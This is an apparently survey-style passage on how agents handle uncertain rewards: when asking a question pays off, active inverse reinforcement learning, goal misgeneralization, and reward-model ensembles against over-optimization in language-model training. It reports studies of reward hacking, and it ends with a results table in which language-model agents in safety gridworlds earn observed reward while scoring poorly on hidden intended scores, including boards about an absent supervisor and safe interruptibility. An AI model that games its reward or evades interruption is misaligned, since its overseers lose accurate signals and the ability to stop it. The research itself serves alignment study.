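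The belief update also needs a model of how the person answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) starts from an assistance game, in which a person who knows the reward function and an agent that doesn't both try to maximize it. Fixing a model of the person's behavior reduces the game to a POMDP, which can still be hard for standard methods. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the widely used learning algorithm PPO failed on a complex game of this kind, probably because the shared reward also depends on what the person does, which makes it a noisy signal. The paper instead used an extension of AlphaZero, which plans by searching ahead.

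Sometimes the agent learns about the reward later without asking. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that learns its reward function only after a delay. Until then, its best behavior trades off expected reward against the ability to do well under many possible reward functions. On the two-route grid, suppose one known cell lies between the start and the strip. The agent can walk to that cell and still finish in 6 steps across the strip or 10 around it. If it expects to hear from the owner within one step, it should go there first, because this keeps both routes available without lengthening either.

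### What one question is worth on the two-route grid

Suppose the owner will say truthfully, before the agent sets out, whether the strip is harmless or harmful. The agent crosses if it is harmless, for a return of −6, and otherwise takes the detour, for −10. The average return is 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−10) = −6.4, compared with −8 for crossing without asking. Under the mean rule, the agent should ask if doing so reduces its return by less than 1.6.

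| Rule | Without the question | With a free answer | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | −8 | −6.4 | 1.6 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | −10 | −6.8 | 3.2 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | −10 | −7.6 | 2.4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Maximin | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Minimax regret without randomizing | Regret 4 | Regret 0 | 4 |
| Minimax regret with randomizing | Regret 3.2 | Regret 0 | 3.2 |

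Asking doesn't improve the maximin score. Maximin scores a plan only by its worst case, which here is the answer "costly", and after that answer the agent takes the detour it would have taken anyway. The 90% chance of saving 4 steps doesn't count, so even a question with a penalty of a hundredth of a step lowers the score from −10 to −10.01.

The same holds whenever each reward has only a lower and an upper bound. Grand-Clément's result for maximin means that even an agent that knew the least favorable reward function was the true one could do no better than the maximin guarantee. Since that function could be the true one, even a perfect answer can't raise the guarantee, and a maximin planner will never give up reward to ask a question. An answer can raise the guarantee only when the candidate set has gaps. For example, if the agent must cross one cell of either terrain A or terrain B, and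 exactly one of them carries a penalty of 10, learning which one raises its guaranteed result from −10 to 0. If the agent could choose by coin toss, its guarantee without the answer would be an expected −5.

Pure worst-case planning is therefore a poor way to decide whether to ask, even for a designer who wants to use it to choose the route. A robot that chooses its route by maximin would average −6.4 with the answer and −10 without it. That gain of 3.6 is more than twice what a robot following the mean rule would get, but a robot that also used maximin to decide whether to ask would not give up any reward for the answer.

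Minimax regret behaves very differently because it counts an unnecessary detour as a loss. A fully informed agent has no regret, so the agent will give up as much reward to ask as the regret it would otherwise face. CVaR lies in between. An agent using it would give up the most reward to ask at a moderate level of caution, when it averages over the worst 50% of cases. A less cautious agent would usually have crossed without asking, and a more cautious one gives less weight to the steps it could save.

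A question is worth less when its answer is unreliable. If the owner's answer is correct 90% of the time, hearing "costly" raises the probability that the strip is costly from 0.1 to only 0.5. That is still enough to make the detour better, but the question is worth 1.08 under the mean rule instead of 1.6. If the answer is correct less than about 69% of the time, the agent will cross the strip regardless of the answer, so the question is worth nothing.

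### Questions chosen by regret and by information

Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose questions as well as plans. The agent asks whether the reward for one action in one state is at least the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. In one strategy, the agent asks about the reward with the widest interval. In another, it multiplies each interval's width by how often the current plan, or the adversary's rival plan, collects that reward, and asks about the reward with the largest product. The second strategy skips rewards that neither plan collects, because they can't affect the comparison between the two plans.

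On the two-route grid with a penalty between 0 and 10 per cell, suppose the true penalty is 0. The largest regret starts at 4, stays at 4 after a question at 5, falls to 1 after a question at 2.5, and reaches 0 after a question at 1.25. The agent still doesn't know whether the penalty is 0 or 1.2, but the same route is best for both. A single question at 2, where the better route changes, would have settled the choice, so halving the interval is simple but not optimal.

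In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the strategy based on the plans found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. These questions reduced the combined width of the intervals only to 67.8% of its original value, whereas asking about the widest interval reduced it to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. In a server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. With maximin plans, the same strategy asked about 68% of them. In the random MDPs, after the first few questions, choosing questions by regret even led to higher guaranteed returns than choosing them by maximin. This is strong evidence against using maximin to choose questions, at least when answers contain no errors.

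Mindermann and colleagues choose questions by expected information gain instead, the average reduction in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The expected gain can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

where H is entropy. The subtraction avoids questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the person would be guessing.

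Each question shows the designer a few reward functions and asks which leads to the best behavior on the training map. In the plane-ticket example, the program might offer one function that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Alice would prefer an available $7 nonstop flight to either, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. A second kind of question fixes most of the weights and asks her to set the rest.

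The researchers tested this on lists of 100 flights and on 10-by-10 grids with 20 objects to approach or avoid, using a million candidate reward functions. In new environments, actively chosen questions led to much lower regret than random ones. A quick method that builds each question one reward function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions. Larger sets of options gave better results at first, but smaller sets eventually reached lower regret because they forced comparisons between imperfect behaviors.

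Choosing questions by information gain can still favor useless ones. On the two-route grid, an answer about the strip provides 0.47 bits. An answer about a flower bed that no route crosses provides one bit if both answers are equally likely, but it can't improve the route. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore compare the expected reward of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for asking, with the expected reward of acting immediately. On a benchmark of household tasks, their method satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about one fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, the method often answered without asking when the user could easily correct a wrong answer.

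### Batches of maps

An agent may not be able to learn every weight from one training map, however many questions it asks. Liampas addressed this by grouping 12-by-12 gridworlds into batches. The program chose the question with the highest information gain over the whole batch, and a simulated person picked the best reward function for each map separately.

| Maps per batch | Questions per batch | Batches | Questions until the robot found the true reward | Separate answers |
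|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

With a single map, performance came close to optimal after about 50 questions, but the robot never fully identified the reward, so varied maps were more useful than further questions about the same one. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, which would have saved the person work. This failed because the reward function that did best overall often did poorly on particular maps, and the robot's belief never settled.

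The cautious planners in this experiment had no influence on the choice of questions. Their caution didn't slow learning, because the robot learned only from the answers, not from where it drove. A robot that learns by visiting places could get stuck, because it wouldn't learn about the unfamiliar terrain it avoids.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

An agent can also ask for a demonstration from a particular starting point. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) choose the point where the current plan might lose the most. Their method, ActiveVaR, samples rewards from the posterior and plans for the most probable one. For each starting point, it computes how far this plan falls short of the best plan for each sampled reward, then takes the 95th percentile of these losses. The agent requests a demonstration where this percentile is highest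 and stops once it is below a chosen threshold for every starting point.

On the two-route grid, the most probable candidate is "harmless", so the plan is to cross. Crossing loses 16 with probability 0.1, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 16 and the agent asks. If "costly" had a probability of 0.04, the 95th percentile would be 0 and the agent would not ask, although under the mean rule it would still give up as much as 0.64 in reward for an answer.

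In 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced losses faster than a method that asks for the expert's action where it is hardest to predict. An information-gain method that asked people to criticize the robot's own paths learned more per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose each one, versus 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. The 95th percentile also worked as a stopping rule in a simulated table-setting task, because it stayed above the robot's actual worst placement error.

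*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requests demonstrations to learn where the agent's own plan is wrong. An earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions have the highest entropy, can fail completely. In a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert's choice stays unpredictable and the earlier method requests demonstrations from there forever. Information-gain methods learned an optimal policy in the same grid within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

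They also prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but the bound is extremely loose. For 100 cells, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of 100 cells with two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited cells met the same regret criterion within 50 single-action demonstrations and did clearly better than ActiveVaR. When the agent could start anywhere on a smaller grid, ActiveVaR did about as well as the information-gain methods. Targeting the agent's likely mistakes is therefore most useful when much of the grid doesn't matter.

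All these methods need a posterior that reflects what the agent doesn't know. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) let the agent request up to 30 short demonstrations in random grids. QVIRL learned almost as well as sampling from the exact posterior, while the overconfident AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. In the simulated game Lunar Lander, QVIRL learned much faster when requests were chosen by ActiveVaR or information gain than when they were random.

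The agent may also choose the environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects environments by a maximin criterion applied to regret. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues choose the environment expected to add the most information about the weights. With 100 random mazes, their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were unreachable. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders evenly over the open cells, which reveals that those cells are all worth the same.

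Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much demonstrations can reduce the error in the inferred reward. They split this error into a part that some available environment can reveal and a part that none can. More demonstrations shrink the first part but can't reduce the second. If no available map contains lava, the second part includes the error in lava's weight.

### What simulated answers cannot show

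Nearly all these results come from experiments with simulated people. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, a program used the true reward function to answer every question without error. Mindermann and colleagues drew answers from the same formula that their agent used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues likewise gave their agent the expert's correct β. Brown, Cui and Niekum controlled the car themselves in their driving test. Such experiments can show that a method asks useful questions if its model of the person is right, but they can't test whether the model is right.

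People might tire after 50 questions, misread the options or change their minds. Mindermann and colleagues assumed that larger sets of options would not make answers worse, which favors larger sets in their comparison. Liampas points out that a real person doesn't know the true reward function either and would struggle to judge one from its weights, and suggests displaying the resulting paths. Users simulated by a language model, as in the household tasks, can at least give answers that the agent's user model doesn't predict exactly. But that user model also relies on a language model, so the two may make the same errors about how people respond.

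A robot with a wrong model of the person it assists can be worse than no robot. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), this could happen when the robot assumed that the person already knew which options were good, though the person was still learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why. What a robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done in other circumstances. If an owner says "keep off" about every kind of ground, the answer gives no information about the strip. A robot that treats the answer as 90% reliable will still raise its probability that the strip is costly from 0.1 to 0.5.

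### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Even truthful answers can make an agent nearly certain of a wrong reward function. Suppose the owner doesn't mind tracks across two cells of lawn, but any crossing of more than four cells leaves a visible scar, which carries an extra penalty of 60. The agent considers only two possibilities, that crossing lawn has no penalty or that it has a penalty of 10 per cell. It asks about five different two-cell strips, and the owner says each is fine to cross. If the agent treats each answer as 90% reliable, the probability it assigns to the 10-per-cell penalty falls from 0.1 to about two in a million.

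The agent then reaches a lawn eight cells wide, with a detour that takes 4 extra steps. It drives across and ends up 56 worse off than if it had gone around. A cautious rule applied to a thousand posterior samples would almost certainly make the same choice, because none of the samples would include a high penalty for crossing the lawn. Maximin over the original list would take the detour, but it would do so whatever the owner had answered. The agent also sees no reason to ask again. It values another answer at about 0.0001 steps, because it now assigns so little probability to the only mistake it can model.

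Every robust rule scores a plan only on the candidate reward functions in its set, so none limits the loss under a reward function outside that set. In Regan and Boutilier's method, a single wrong answer can cause the same problem by permanently excluding the true reward function, and the method may then report a regret of zero.

Mindermann and colleagues found this failure in an experiment. They gave the simulated designer a reward function that included products of features, then ran the inference once with only linear candidates and once with candidates that allowed such products. With only linear candidates, the agent became confident (its entropy was low) but had high regret on new maps. Allowing products led to much better results, even though the questions still used linear reward functions.

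The obvious remedy is to add candidates to the list. In the lawn example, a candidate that penalizes only long crossings would fit the five answers as well as "harmless" does. The answers would not change the relative probability of the two, so the agent would have a reason to ask about longer crossings. But someone has to think of that candidate. With 20 features, including squares and pairwise products adds 210 weights, which take more answers and computation to learn. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network, but leave this to future work.

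Another remedy is to add candidates along the way. In the system of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model reads the conversation, proposes new descriptions of what the user may want and can drop old ones. This makes the list less rigid, but the model can propose only what the conversation or its training suggests, and five positive answers about short strips do not suggest anything about long scars.

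Liampas's experiment introduced new features in every batch, but it did not test whether the robot could notice that a feature was missing from its list. The program's list already contained every feature, with the later ones set to zero on the early maps. The robot therefore had to learn only unknown weights for known features, which is easier.

An agent can also check whether any candidate explains the answers well. Suppose the owner approves six crossings and rejects four because those four were long. The agent would become 99.9% sure that the lawn is harmless, but if it were, the owner would reject four or more crossings out of ten only about 1.3% of the time, so the agent should doubt its list of candidates. The check can't help when a wrong candidate fits every answer, as in the original example.

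Treating answers as less reliable only delays the error. At 70% reliability, the probability of "costly" falls to 0.0016 after the five approvals and to about 0.00002 after ten. Mindermann and colleagues note the corresponding trade-off for β, where a low value makes learning inefficient and a high value can lead to overfitting.

Letting the owner interrupt the robot doesn't depend on the list. An owner who sees the robot set off across the wide lawn can stop it before the fifth cell, whatever the robot believes. This works only if the owner is watching and the damage doesn't happen on the first step, as it would with lava.

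## Tests with trained neural networks

The planners described so far worked from an explicit list or distribution of candidate rewards. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually has neither. Training adjusts its parameters until its behavior earns a high reward, and several goals may explain that behavior equally well. Designers can still apply the decision rules elsewhere, for example when choosing the situations in which a network trains or combining several learned reward models into one score.

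### Levels that cannot tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained on a correct reward function keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. A mouse moves through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to head for the corner will still find its way through new mazes, but it will ignore cheese that lies elsewhere. The corner is a proxy goal that arises as a by-product of training, not a proxy reward that a designer wrote down.

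Each maze is a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing by C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. The share of training levels that are distinguishing is α, and all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops at a policy within some small ε of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, one of these acceptable policies is optimal for the proxy goal. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, heading for the corner lowers the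 average return by at most 0.01. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same policy may lose nearly all of the return. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because the proof does not model the architecture and training that determine which acceptable policy a network learns.

Their second theorem concerns minimax regret. Levels take the role of candidates, and an adversary picks the mixture of levels. Any policy within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret is then within ε of the best true return on every mixture of the same levels, including whatever mixture it meets after training. Because the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, however rare the level is. Conversely, any policy within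 ε of the best return on every mixture is within ε of minimax regret.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many levels, that the agent sees the whole level, and that nothing outside the set turns up later. It also assumes that the adversary finds the worst mixture of levels, although an adversary that falls slightly short weakens the guarantee only by the amount it misses. Finally, it assumes that the designer can train the agent in distinguishing levels and has a reward function that is correct there. Having a correct reward function is the most demanding assumption, because unusual levels are where a hand-written one is most likely to be wrong, as with lava in Lavaland, and selecting levels by regret concentrates training on them. If the reward function is wrong in those levels, the agent would presumably learn the error more thoroughly than it would in ordinary training. Abdel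 Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in such cases and leave the problem to later work.

### Hidden weights compared with visible levels

Regret can fall to zero in the maze problem because one reward function is correct everywhere and the agent can see what varies. On the two-route grid, the map is fixed but the agent can't see which weights are correct, so regret can't fall to zero.

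Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for agents that don't see everything, which covers hidden weights if we treat each candidate reward as a hidden level. The guarantee is then weaker by the difference between the lowest achievable maximum regret and the lowest achievable regret on the mixture that actually occurs. On the two-route grid, the lowest maximum regret is 3.2, from crossing the strip with probability 0.2. If "costly" really has a probability of 0.1, the lowest regret on the mixture is 1.6, from always crossing. The difference is therefore 1.6, which is also how far the minimax-regret agent's average return of −9.6 falls below the mean rule's −8. Minimax regret ideally gives up no reward in any level if the agent can see what matters, but otherwise protecting against one candidate lowers the agent's return under another.

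### Cheese, dishes, keys and chests

The experiments used three families of mazes, each 13 by 13 cells with a 25% chance of a wall in each cell.

| Environment | Ordinary training levels | Rare training levels and test levels | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Mouse goes to the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | Mouse goes to the dish, which ends the trip |
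| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Mouse collects keys it doesn't need |

In the third environment, only opening chests earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is nearly the right policy. The researchers varied the share of rare levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested shares of 0 and 1 for comparison.

The tests compared ordinary training, called domain randomization, with two regret-based methods. Domain randomization draws fresh levels from a fixed mixture, so it follows the mean rule. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main tests, these edits could turn one rare distinguishing level into many similar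 ones, but they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. The researchers also tried an ideal version that uses a graph algorithm to compute the highest possible return exactly.

Domain randomization failed on the test levels until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. At 1% in the corner environment, all the regret-based methods succeeded. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The failing agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on the test levels they scored well on the proxy goal but badly on the true one.

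The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long to run, so part of their advantage could have come from extra computation. A longer test in the dish environment makes this unlikely. When distinguishing levels were very rare, domain randomization with 1,500 million training steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved with 200 million.

The exact thresholds mean little outside these mazes. In the dish environment, the agent's input repeated the dish's position in six channels but gave the cheese only one. When each had one channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

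The practical methods also did not achieve what the theorem guarantees. Every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because a selector can't replay a level it never draws. Some agents that handled most cheese positions still failed at a few others.

In the key environment, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent that wanders around collecting keys rarely earns a high return in a level with only three chests, so the best return it has achieved there is also low. The estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from this best return, so it is small even though the true regret is large. The adversary is then more likely to choose other levels, and ACCEL's edits produce more of them.

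When the researchers let the edits move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the original training mixture contained no distinguishing levels. But someone had to include moving the cheese among the possible edits. As with a missing candidate reward, the method protects only against differences that the designer's setup can represent.

### Maximin and unsolvable mazes

An adversary that uses return instead of regret is a maximin adversary, which searches for levels where the agent earns least. The agent earns nothing in mazes where it heads for an empty corner, but every agent also earns nothing in a maze where walls cut off the cheese. If the set contains one such unsolvable maze, every policy's lowest return is zero, so all policies are equally good under maximin, including one that ignores the cheese. An unsolvable maze doesn't affect maximum regret, because the best possible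 return there is also zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the corner and key environments. In the corner environment, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated mazes. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

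### One formula for three ensemble rules

The reward is also uncertain when language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the original model. It equals a coefficient τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Since the reward model is only an estimate, strong optimization tends to find answers whose predicted reward is too high.

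One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces three ways of doing this to a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues: average the scores (the mean rule), take the lowest (maximin), or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average (a variance penalty). Each rule is applied to one answer at a time. Early ensemble studies found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but gave little guidance on which to use.

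Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one problem. Suppose reward model i gives an answer the score rᵢ and has probability pᵢ. An adversary may replace the probabilities with others, qᵢ, to make the answer look worse, but it pays for moving away from p. The answer's effective reward is the minimum over q of

Σ qᵢrᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, while keeping the sum of the qᵢ at 1, gives

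qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)

The adversary thus shifts probability toward low scores. Putting this q back into the expression cancels the rᵢ terms and leaves

effective reward = −τ log Z = −τ log Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)

If τ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and the effective reward is the mean. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. In between, it expands into

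mean − variance/(2τ) + further terms

and the further terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution. The variance penalty is then exact.

For example, suppose ten equally trusted reward models score two answers. All ten give answer A a score of 6. Nine give answer B an 8, and the tenth gives it −2. B's scores have a mean of 7 and a variance of 9. A's effective reward is 6 for every τ.

| τ | Adversary's probability for B's low score | Effective reward of B | B's mean minus variance/(2τ) |
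|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 23% | 6.41 | 6.55 |
| 5 | 45% | 5.53 | 6.10 |
| 1 | Over 99% | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | Over 99% | −1.42 | −11 |

The exact formula ranks A first once τ is below about 6.6, but the variance penalty does so only below 4.5, so the two give different choices at τ = 5. For small τ, the variance-penalized score falls below −2, which is lower than the score from any reward model. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the further terms well. With five members and normally distributed scores, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

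Training makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times exp(effective reward/τ), so the answer with the lower effective reward can still appear. If the original model produced A and B equally often, then at τ = 5 B has a probability of 55% under the mean rule and 48% under the cautious formula. The KL penalty limits how far either rule moves the probabilities from those of the original model.

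Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's τ equal to the KL coefficient, which leaves designers one less setting to tune, but they say that the two have different roles and needn't match. They also derive an optimistic version with the signs reversed, τ log Σ pᵢ exp(rᵢ/τ), which treats uncertainty as a bonus and gives B a value of 7.55 at τ = 5. The mathematics doesn't determine whether to be cautious or optimistic. The argument for caution is that optimization selects for overrated answers, so an unusually high score is more likely than usual to be an error.

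### The zero point of a reward model

Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so each reward model's zero is arbitrary, just as it is for candidate rewards. Suppose we add 10 to both scores from the tenth model above. It still scores A 8 points above B. A's lowest score across the ensemble stays at 6, but B's rises from −2 to 8, so the worst-case rule now selects B. The models' scores therefore need a common reference point before we take the minimum.

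*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds such a correction into a method that needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, and the change in each answer's probability gives an implied reward. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one model on each. It adjusts each model's implied reward by subtracting that model's average over answers to the same prompt in the other subsets, then takes the lowest adjusted value across the models for each answer.

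Leaving out the correction, suppose one model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The lower probability for each answer is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so PEPO outputs A two thirds of the time, compared with 55% if it averaged the two models' probabilities. PEPO generates an answer by drawing from one of the models and rejecting some of the draws. Here it would keep only 30% of them, so disagreement between the models slows it down. Barla and colleagues report better results than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Their formal guarantee covers only finite sets of prompts and answers.

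### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose all ten reward models overrate long answers by 5 points. The mean and the lowest score both rise by 5, and the variance doesn't change. Adding 5 to every rᵢ in the formula for the effective reward also raises the result by exactly 5, whatever τ is, so none of the rules can remove the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn this into a general result. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and split the error into a part c that all J judges share and an independent part u of each judge's own. Then

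variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share an error. If five judges have a shared error with variance Var(c) = 4 and individual errors with variance Var(u) = 1, their disagreement is only 0.8, but the variance of their average error is 4.2. With no shared error and Var(u) = 10, their disagreement is ten times as large, at 8, but the variance of their average error is 2.

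No analysis of the scores alone can solve this. If we add some amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores don't change. The same scores could therefore come from a good answer or from judges who all overrate a worse one. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how errors arise.

Selection makes such errors more serious. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the judges' average score has error variance v and its errors have no unusually heavy tails, the winner's score is overstated on average by at most √(2v log N), apart from a constant for the prompt. With N = 32, an error variance of 1 for each judge and a correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors, this limit is 2.6 for one judge, 2.1 for four and 1.9 for infinitely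 many, so adding more judges soon helps little. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They also compared six ways of combining scores on school math problems, using five reward models and a weak language model that solved only 3% of the problems. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The plain average selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the variance-style penalty and a weighting based on correlated errors each selected one for 13, and the best single model did so for 9. None of the differences from the plain average was statistically reliable. The test was too small to rank the top rules, which were only one problem apart, but even they missed at least 31 of the 44 problems that had a correct candidate.

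Ensembling itself helped a little, with ensembles of five judges selecting correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Disagreement between ensemble members can be a useful signal when their errors differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in gridworlds for agents that discount rewards when value estimates or simulated annotators disagree.

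If researchers check an ensemble against one stronger outside judge, they can't distinguish that judge's random mistakes from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside judges with independent errors avoids this problem. But the two judges they examined correlated at 0.42 on the math problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When a prompt has no exact answer, it is also hard to say which judge to believe.

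### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A different approach assumes that errors arise on answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-N selection with a single reward model. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are usually poor on unfamiliar answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score.

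The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to N = 512 answers per problem. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the table, the first number is the highest accuracy at any N, in percent, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
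| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, generating more answers eventually made the selection worse, and the decline was severe on BigBench-Hard. The penalty greatly reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward model made the selection worse there. In this setting, much of the benefit came from relying less on a bad reward estimate.

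Part of the explanation may be that the penalty works as a format check. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. That answer also lacked the required format for its final number, which typical training answers had. In another problem, a short, correct answer rose from 976th place to first. The paper doesn't separate format checking from a more general ability to notice errors.

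Familiarity is a useful signal only if the predictor network learns to reproduce the features imperfectly. Larger predictor networks reproduced them more accurately, with an error of 0.127 compared with 0.24 to 0.28 for the small ones, but selection with them was slightly worse, apparently because they had also become good at predicting unfamiliar answers. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's gave a much worse result, 74.9% compared with 81.0% at the same penalty strength and N = 512.

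The method has the same weakness as the robot that avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. It penalizes unusual answers, even those that are unusual because they are better than the rest. It also can't detect errors on answers that look entirely normal. If long answers were common in training, the method would not correct for reward models that all overrate them.

### Language-model agents in safety gridworlds

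A language model agent has probably been trained on text describing lava as dangerous, information that a robot in Lavaland has no access to. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested how such agents behave in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small boards from 2017 that reinforcement-learning researchers use to study unsafe behavior. Four models received each board as text and chose one move at a time. The prompts named the available actions but gave no goal, reward or safety rule. On some boards, the observed reward differs from a hidden score for the behavior the designer wanted. The table shows results for two of the four models.

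| Board | Score | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Approximate maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Observed | 28.1 | 25.8 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor | Hidden | 13.4 | 12.3 | 40 |
| Boat Race | Hidden | 12.7 | 48.4 | 45 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Hidden | −17.8 | 41.3 | 40 |
| Island Navigation | Same for both | 46.0 | 45.5 | 45 |
| Distributional Shift | Same for both | −34.1 | −6.5 | 40 |

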